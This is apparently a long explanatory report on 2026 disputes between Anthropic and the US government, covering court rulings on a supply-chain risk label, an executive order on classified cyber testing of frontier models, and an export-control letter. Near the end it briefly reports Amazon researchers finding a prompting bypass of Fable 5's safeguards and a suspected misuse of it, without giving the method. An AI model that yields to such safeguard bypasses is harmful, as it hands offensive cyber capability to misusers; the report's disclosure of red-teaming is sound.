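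The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic therefore launched Mythos with one designation suspended and the other in force. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision in early June.

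Lin gave her final ruling on August 27, mostly in Anthropic's favour. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. By then the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military systems. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

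Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. The Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after the disagreement reached the press. Michael wrote the justification for the designation only after Hegseth announced it.

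A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority held that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference under the broader 2018 law. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

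The courts were closer on the technology than these results suggest. Anthropic can't alter a model it has delivered, but it decides how the next version will behave. Lin thought the Pentagon could deal with this by testing each new version before using it. The D.C. Circuit stressed that the military would need new versions and that Anthropic would shape them. Tests can miss a refusal that appears only in an unusual situation, so the risk is real, but any company that trains AI models poses it. Anthropic differed from other companies because it had refused the contract term and criticised the Pentagon in public. The courts disagreed about which of these had led to the designation.

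Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law required deliberate deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. That risk is the main reason the ruling matters to other developers, since they all train their models to refuse some requests.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the rehearing. In three major cases since 2018, the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the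 executive branch.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from military contractors altogether.

### Pressure beyond the lost contract

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue alone, far more than it would lose from the Pentagon agreement. It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon. Anthropic had good reason to give a high estimate because it was seeking an injunction, but there was more specific evidence that customers were worried. More than a hundred businesses asked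 Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

Customers began to react before the Pentagon completed any formal step. On March 2, the next business day after the two posts, the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher sent clients an alert, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026), which noted that neither post cited any legal authority. A week later, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned defence contractors that government customers or larger contractors might tell them to stop using Anthropic's products.

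In court, the government took a much narrower view of its measures. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and that the section 3252 designation did not even stop them from using it as a general tool to write software for a national security system. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, though he never withdrew the order.

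A contractor gains little by relying on such distinctions if its largest customer might take offence. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the biggest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by September 1, or risk losing all their business with the Pentagon. Within a month it told them to "stand by" and warned that the instructions might change again as the litigation developed. Lockheed Martin declined to comment directly on the letter but said it followed the directions of the president and the Pentagon.

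The harm to Anthropic has been smaller than it feared. The government pointed out that the company's valuation had risen and that its federal contracts had not yet ended. Lin replied that her injunction was the reason. But Anthropic says the blacklisting has already cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation before a planned stock-market listing, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

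Neither law allows the Pentagon to stop a company from releasing a model to the public. The designation could affect a release only indirectly, by making the company more anxious to avoid another fight with the government.

### The NSA keeps using Mythos

In April, two unnamed sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. One of them said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. The NSA was among the organisations with access that Anthropic had not named publicly. At the time, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security.

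Later reports suggested that the NSA was using the model for more than defence. In June, Gizmodo's *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic*, drawing partly on the Financial Times, reported that the agency was using Mythos in offensive cyber operations, probably against China and Iran. Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt its models, though it was unclear whether they helped with operations. In August, officials were more cautious, telling the New York Times that the NSA had permission to use Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the military's defences and look for weaknesses in foreign networks.

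The Pentagon had allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so some continued use was consistent with its rules. The NSA's adoption of Mythos is harder to explain, because the model was new and the Pentagon had just excluded its supplier. Senior NSA officials argued that detecting and patching flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far more difficult without Mythos. One recently departed official said that giving it up would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

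By early May, the White House was also drafting guidance that would let agencies adopt new Anthropic models despite the Pentagon's designation, Axios reported. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the White House budget office had already begun setting up procedures for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA had started deploying it.

### The White House objects to wider access

While officials arranged their own access, the White House reportedly objected to giving Mythos to more organisations. It was reportedly concerned about security and feared that demand from new users would crowd out the government's own use.

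The security argument is plausible, because every additional organisation brings more employees who could misuse the model and more accounts that an attacker could steal. But an organisation without access loses its head start on attackers. Whether wider access makes the public safer therefore depends on who the new users are and how well they protect their accounts. A bank with a large security team is a better candidate than a small firm that would struggle to fix the flaws the model found.

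The worry about crowding out has more to do with the government's interests as a customer. Running a large model takes a lot of computing power, so heavy use by new organisations could leave agencies with slower or more limited service. The government could pay Anthropic to reserve capacity instead of keeping other organisations out, but the Pentagon's designation probably made an ordinary contract of that kind difficult for the NSA.

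These reasons can also conflict. If a hospital network can use Mythos safely, an official responsible for public security should want the network to have it, but an official worried about the NSA's share of the computing power still has a reason to refuse. An outside organisation that doesn't get access can't tell which concern was the reason.

### What the pressure achieved

The government may have needed Mythos too much to press Anthropic hard. The NSA's use of the model and the White House's efforts to get around the designation support this reading. A former official told the New York Times that "panic set in" when the Pentagon realised it had barred itself from what could be the most powerful new cyberweapon in history.

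This reading fits the NSA and the White House better than it fits the Pentagon's leaders. The Pentagon's leaders defended the designation in two courts and said in August that they had replaced Claude on close to 100% of the military systems that once used it. Asked in May whether Anthropic could do anything to regain the department's favour, Michael said, "not at the Department of War", the name the Pentagon now uses. Even the Air Force's retreat is weak evidence of need, because its new instructions depended on the litigation.

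On the other reading, the government's purchasing power and Anthropic's wish for good relations with officials shaped the release anyway. Anthropic had reasons to listen. When Amodei went to the White House in April, the agenda covered the government's use of Mythos and Anthropic's wider plans and security practices. The White House could also make it easier or harder for civilian agencies to buy from Anthropic, which had just lost its main military customer.

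But the pressure cannot explain the original restrictions, which Anthropic announced before the White House objected to wider access. The government's purchasing power also failed to make Anthropic drop its two limits on military use, even when the company expected to lose billions of dollars. If Anthropic then withheld Mythos from more organisations because the White House asked, it was most likely because this request was much easier to accept. Anthropic already believed that Mythos was dangerous in the wrong hands, and limiting access did not require it to abandon a principle.

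The government's need for Mythos, which made the blacklisting hard to enforce, may also have made the White House less willing to let other organisations use the model. The more the NSA relied on Mythos, the more reason officials had to worry about other users taking up its capacity.

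## The 2026 executive order and its unpublished testing framework

Anthropic and the White House had no set procedure for deciding who should get Mythos and when. Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409, told agencies to create one for models of this kind. The order is public and three pages long. Around August 1, the administration finished the framework for carrying out the order, but it has shown the framework only to selected companies.

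### The clauses of section 3

Most of the order deals with the government's own computer systems, but Section 3 covers the release of new models. In it, the White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified test and to design a voluntary framework with developers.

Clause (a) describes a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good a model is at hacking. The agencies also choose the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Only cyber capabilities matter, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its own model did.

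The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. The phrase is unclear and could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether each model passes it. Defense One, like most commentators, read it as a decision on each model, while Senator Budd's office read it as a decision about when to share assessments with developers.

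The order gives a developer that disagrees with the NSA no way to appeal, and it states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected to this on the day of the signing: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label" (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026). But the label has no direct legal effect on the developer, and mainly makes the model eligible for the voluntary steps in clause (b).

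Clause (b) gives developers three options:

- They can ask the government whether a model they are still developing is a covered frontier model.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against theft by insiders.
- They can work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

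The order doesn't say who decides if a developer and the government disagree about a partner. Legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that joint selection lets officials pick winners and losers, and that organisations left off the list may be less prepared for new attacks, but they still thought the security benefits were worth it.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme, but they can still use their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, ten days later. Several news reports, including Defense One's, describe the clause as a ban on licensing, which is broader than its wording.

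### When the 30 days begin and end

Under the order, the government gets access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government is also a trusted partner.

Many summaries wrongly count the testing period back from a model's public release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the government would test models up to 30 days before their release to the public, and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* also counted from public release. The Congressional Research Service described the timing correctly.

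The difference can be a month or more. Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to trusted partners on October 1 and to release it publicly on November 1:

| Date | What the order allows |
|---|---|
| August | The developer asks whether the model will count as a covered frontier model |
| September 1 | Government access begins, at the earliest |
| October 1 | Trusted partners get the model |
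| November 1 | The public gets the model |

Officials could therefore have the model for a month before any outside company did, and for two months before the public did. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead, government access would start on October 2, the day after the partners got the model. Officials would then have no time to find a dangerous flaw before dozens of outside organisations were using the model.

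The order doesn't say whether the government keeps its access after the 30 days end on October 1. It sets no minimum gap between partner access and public release, so the developer could release the model to everyone on October 2. It also doesn't explain how to count the 30 days if a developer skips the partner stage, though officials would presumably count back from public release.

It is also unclear how the government would answer the developer's question in August. Somebody has to run the classified test before anyone can know whether the model passes the threshold. Either the developer would have to give officials an early version of the model, or the government would have to share the test with company staff who have security clearances. The order doesn't say whether this earlier testing counts toward the 30 days.

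During those 30 days, the government might learn how a model was developed as well as see its answers. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about how they built their models, what data they trained them on and what their own red teams found. Collecting these details in federal systems would create a target for hackers and spies.

The effect on release dates depends on how finished the model is when officials get it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said a 30-day period would let companies comply "without delaying new model releases". This could be true if the developer would have spent those 30 days on its own final tests anyway. But in August officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. A company that does this and then waits up to 30 days will probably release its model later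 than it otherwise would have.

### If the developer declines

The developer in this example could also ignore the framework, give the model to its partners on October 1 and release it on November 1. The order sets no penalty for this. It also doesn't compel companies to share information about their models, as Axios pointed out in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The NSA could still test the public version in November and designate it a covered frontier model, but by then it would be too late to patch software before the model's release.

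The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. For developers that do take part, the order sets no pass mark and doesn't require them to fix what the testers find or to delay release until the testers are satisfied.

Whether pressure by other means, such as export controls, can make a voluntary scheme unlawful is a separate legal question.

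### Who should do the testing

The order also settled, at least on paper, the dispute between the spy agencies and the Commerce Department over who should evaluate models. That dispute had sharply split the administration in May, according to two unnamed people cited in the Washington Post story *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku). The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that ONCD had proposed a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence.

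The security agencies' supporters argued that a model able to find and exploit software flaws by itself should be tested by people who do such work for a living. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to have early access to such models, but he wanted Commerce to have a role too, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

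Commerce officials replied that companies would be less willing to cooperate if the intelligence agencies ran the evaluations. This objection is serious because the scheme is voluntary and can't test the models of companies that stay away. An AI company with customers abroad may not want them to think that a spy agency has had access to its products. Commerce could also point to CAISI, which, as Lawfare noted, had a head start in building the expertise to test models.

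Commerce lost most of this argument. The order doesn't mention CAISI. The three lead agencies must consult Commerce, through NIST, when they build the test and the framework, but the NSA's director need not consult Commerce about a determination. The order also leaves out the proposed centre under the director of national intelligence. The Treasury, which has little history of testing software, comes first among the lead agencies.

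Officials have since defended splitting the work between several agencies by saying that AI affects so many industries, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. That is a fair reason to consult many agencies, but it doesn't explain why the agency with the most experience testing companies' models has such a small role.

### The draft and the cancelled signing

Trump nearly signed an earlier version on May 21. Under that draft, developers would have shared their models at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a May 20 report based on a summary of the draft and unnamed sources. The leaked text already ruled out mandatory licensing in the same words as the final order.

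The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the ceremony, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and said the order could get in the way of America's lead over China.

Unnamed sources gave several other explanations. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had each spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. One source said that Trump "just hates regulation". Some sources in Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives couldn't attend. That might explain a new date for the ceremony, but not why Trump criticised the order or why his aides then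 rewrote part of it.

Sacks reportedly told Trump that some in the industry feared a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement and slow American companies. The 90-day period was the most obvious problem. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, so the government could have had several under review at once. A technology industry source also asked why the Treasury should lead on software flaws, and whether a company sharing a model with the US government could still let allied governments test it before release.

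Trump also faced pressure from the other side. Days before the cancelled signing, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other MAGA figures had urged him to make testing mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that cancelling the order wouldn't keep the government out of AI, because officials would still seek access to models, but privately and on terms that varied from case to case.

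Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order within two weeks, according to WIRED, which cited two unnamed officials. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the White House that their models would only become more powerful, so it couldn't put off a decision forever. Trump approved the order after a meeting on the night of June 1, which Sacks joined by phone. Aides finished the text the next morning and Trump signed it that day.

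WIRED's sources said that little of substance changed except the cut to 30 days, which Sacks called a "game changer". The cut may have been smaller than it looked. If the draft counted from public release, as Axios reported, the developer in the example above would have had to share its model by August 3. Under the final order, government access could start on September 1, only 29 days later. But Axios may have described the draft imprecisely, as many outlets later did with the order.

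### What is known about the framework

On August 3 a White House official said that the framework had been "complete by the deadline" but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than these three.

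The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Other reports also name Google. One source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

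It is less clear who has agreed to take part. Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting accepted the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements. Both reports could be true if the companies agreed informally. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. But attending a briefing doesn't commit a company to handing over its next model, and the government hasn't published a list of companies that have promised to do so.

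Most of what the public knows about the text comes from unnamed people briefed at the meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4 cited. They described these terms:

- A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks.
- The framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".
- Nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release.
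- The government keeps submitted models in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

If these accounts are accurate, the framework doesn't quite match the order. The order defines covered models by their cyber capabilities alone, whereas the framework's "national security risks" could also include help with biological or chemical weapons. The order also doesn't distinguish between closed and open-weight models. Companies can't easily predict whether a model will meet either definition, because the order's threshold is secret and the framework's terms are vague.

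Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. This probably refers to government employees, because the order calls for protection against insiders when the government has access and the other reported rules concern how submitted models are stored. Only the framework's text could confirm this. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. Under that reading, a company could not use its new model internally while the government examined it, which would be a far heavier burden than anything in the order.

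The decision to leave out open models is the hardest to defend on security grounds. Testing before release should matter most for these models, since a developer can't recall them afterwards. But the administration had other priorities, and on the day of the meeting Cairncross called open-source AI "vital" and said the government wanted the whole world to prefer American versions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

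A voluntary American scheme could have covered American open models, though it would have done little about Chinese ones. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Developers of American open models now avoid a review that might slow them down, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they weren't sure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

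Allied governments know little more. The order lets developers and officials choose trusted partners together, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether a foreign government would qualify. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. The industry raised a similar question about the draft in May, and the answer was still not public in October.

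### Whether the testing has begun

In August, NSA deputy director Kosiba spoke of wanting every model. Defense One noted that the remarks didn't show that the programme was fully running or that any company had submitted a model through it. Kosiba described many conversations with frontier AI companies but didn't name any of them.

The NSA has reason to want models for its own use as well as for testing. In a separate directive of June 5, Trump told the intelligence and defence agencies to give their staff access to the most advanced models without delay, and to buy from a range of suppliers. Kosiba may have been speaking as a customer as much as a tester. The two roles can conflict, because an agency that finds a model useful for its own hacking has less reason to ask the developer to remove the model's hacking ability.

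Google said on July 21, before the framework was finished, that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. VandeHei wrote in December that the NSA examines unreleased models "more thoroughly than publicly known", but didn't say whether it does so under the framework or through separate arrangements.

CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had still not released the framework, and it remained unpublished on October 13. The government has not released a summary either, so descriptions of the framework still rely on accounts leaked in August.

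### The argument over secrecy

The order classifies the benchmark, with good reason. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. An enemy could learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA most if it saw the test, and perhaps which weaknesses in American systems the test is built around. Some of the rules for storing submitted models should also be kept secret, because a thief could use them to learn where the government keeps the models and who can open them.

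But the order doesn't classify the framework, and the White House hasn't claimed that it is classified. The official who spoke on August 3 said only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Cairncross has made a better argument for keeping the rules informal. He said AI moves so fast that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours, so the government needs a "flexible, adaptable structure" for exchanging information with companies. That is a reason to revise the rules often, but the government could still publish each revision.

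A Semafor columnist suggested that the government may not have much to hide yet, because nobody has worked out how to evaluate these models properly. The vague definitions in the leaked accounts fit this explanation. If it is right, publishing the framework would reveal few secrets and let outside researchers help with the missing parts.

Critics from different political camps want the text released. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The advocacy group ARI said that a rulebook meant to protect the public can't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge of frontier AI, said that oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned". By September, a coalition from left and right was asking the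 White House to publish the framework.

Secrecy also gives large companies a commercial advantage. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) pointed out that only large companies have read the rules. They can plan their release dates and security around the review, and three of them commented on the draft. A smaller developer may not know whether its next model will qualify, or how to prepare, until it asks the government.

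The White House could meet most of these objections without revealing anything from the test. It could publish who may submit a model, how long each step takes, how it chooses trusted partners and what a developer can do if it disagrees with a result. This information seems unlikely to help a hacker.

### Voluntary testing or licensing

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, goes further than asking for publication. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October 13 article for the legal site Lawfare, he calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" (Conner, 2026). He had made the case at length for the Center in August.

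On this view, a government runs a licensing system when it sets the standards for models and decides who gets them early and when the public can have them. Conner concedes that none of the administration's steps amounts to this alone, but argues that together they do. Besides the threat implied by the export controls on Anthropic, Conner cites OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and a July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

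Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that secret rules make abuse easy. Officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Conner has no evidence that either has happened. The article asks Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the president.

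People on the right have reached similar conclusions. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and cited the June interventions as proof. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted that the result would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under Biden.

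The administration replies that the framework is voluntary, and the order's text supports this. White House spokesperson Liz Huston described the policy as "collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security", and Cairncross has argued against a regulatory regime. Just Security adds that Trump couldn't lawfully have created mandatory licensing through this order, because the order cites no statute that would allow it. These points don't address Conner's argument, which is about what companies feel they have to do.

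Conner offers strong evidence of the government's power over developers but weaker evidence about the framework itself. Officials acted against Anthropic and made their request to OpenAI in June, before the framework was finished, and neither action required it. A clear procedure with a 30-day limit might even restrain officials if it replaced private requests that have no limit. It might also make licensing easier to introduce later. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order builds the "scaffolding" for a mandatory regime, because such a regime would need a government test that shows when a model has become dangerous.

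The best evidence for the administration's position would be a case where a developer released a covered frontier model without submitting it and suffered no consequences. No such case is known. Outsiders might not recognise one if it happened, because the threshold is secret and the order doesn't require the NSA to publish its designations.

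## The export-control letter on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday, June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had come out three days earlier. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement for new AI models. The letter covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it shut both models down worldwide that night. Fable 5, the version open to the public, did not return until July 1.

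### The launch and Amazon's report

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to only a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anyone who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards might therefore be able to use hacking abilities that Anthropic had kept from the public since April.

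In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government, UK AISI, private companies and Anthropic's own teams spent a total of thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic said at the launch that someone probably would eventually.

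Accounts from Anthropic's side indicate that the government knew the release was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said it had notified officials several times and they had not objected. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to Dawn's reprint of the Reuters story, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

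Officials were already unhappy about who had access to the earlier Mythos model, according to a Washington Post report summarised in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had shown the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that it planned to add to the access programme, and the administration approved the list. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

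The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the events of the following week were more the occasion for the controls than the cause. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that the Post belongs to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman. This matters because the Post's story makes Amazon's part in the affair look smaller.

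Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and had been testing Fable 5 since its release. Its researchers found a way of prompting the model that got past some of its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Bessent, and he did that day, adding that the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models were a concern.

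Two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon gave that account to Herrera and Nolan. Politico quoted a source who said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon said only that governments often ask it about security risks. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

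### June 12

The two sides disagree about how much time Anthropic had to act before the letter arrived. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull Fable 5. An Anthropic source said that on a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Another source familiar with the company said Anthropic had heard nothing about such a threat before the call.

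David Sacks gave the administration's version in a public post over the weekend, which Nolan summarised. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls. Politico reported that Amodei had argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow, and that Bessent replied that this was a bad decision.

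These accounts agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and that it didn't. They don't establish whether the company could realistically have satisfied officials in another way. Nobody can retrain and test a safeguard in 90 minutes, so by Friday afternoon the offer to "fix" the model was of little use. But Anthropic had already heard about the bypass from Amazon, so it probably knew more about the problem than officials told it by phone. A temporary pause was also possible, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that it would have prevented the whole episode.

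Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the 90-minute deadline expired. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Axios' chronology ties the deadline to the earlier phone call, but some later summaries, including *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane, describe it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter.

### How an is-informed letter works

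An is-informed letter is a private notice in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement can take effect at once and applies only to that company, unlike most export controls, which are public rules for anyone who sells a listed product.

Commerce uses such letters fairly regularly. They typically tell an American maker of chips or chipmaking equipment that it needs a licence to sell to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Wider public restrictions often follow. The Anthropic letter, by contrast, covered every foreign national.

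Reuters and Bloomberg saw copies of the letter. Lutnick ordered Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models.

This ground comes from section 744.22 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations, which lets the bureau require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that somebody will divert a product to military intelligence in a listed country. The list includes China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. The rule covers the intelligence arms of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU, while a separate rule covers other government intelligence agencies.

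Lutnick also relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

Just Security published its analysis before the letter's contents were known. It correctly named the 2018 act as the likely basis, but it tied the power to send is-informed letters to weapons of mass destruction, not military intelligence. Some reports, such as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, say that Lutnick gave no reason. That is compatible with his naming a legal risk, diversion, because he gave no facts to show why the risk had become unacceptable.

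Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used the bypass, but it could not establish what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Anthropic could apply for a licence through Commerce's online portal but was unlikely to get one, because under section 744.22 officials review applications "with a presumption of denial". HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* explained that the licence requirement would last until Commerce sent another letter to change or cancel it. The talks that followed were therefore about getting such a letter.

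### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's own country. So if Anthropic let an Indian engineer in San Francisco use Fable 5, that counted as exporting the model to India.

The deemed-export rule exempts permanent residents, naturalised citizens and certain "protected individuals", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. Under the usual definition, an Anthropic engineer with a green card could have kept working on the models, but a colleague on a temporary work visa could not have. News reports that the letter covered all non-citizens were probably too broad. Losing access still mattered to Anthropic, since many of its foreign-born employees needed the models for their work.

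Customers were a harder problem. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) put the number of people with access to Fable 5 in the hundreds of millions, and the company had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. An internet connection or bank card may show where somebody lives, but not their citizenship. Anthropic would have needed to see passports or similar documents, and any mistake could have led to penalties.

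Turning the models off for everyone was the only quick way to comply with the letter. Officials were unlikely to have been surprised, because by Anthropic's account they had asked for that a few hours earlier. The letter's narrower wording fitted the export laws, which give the Commerce Department power over foreign access but not over what Americans may use in the United States.

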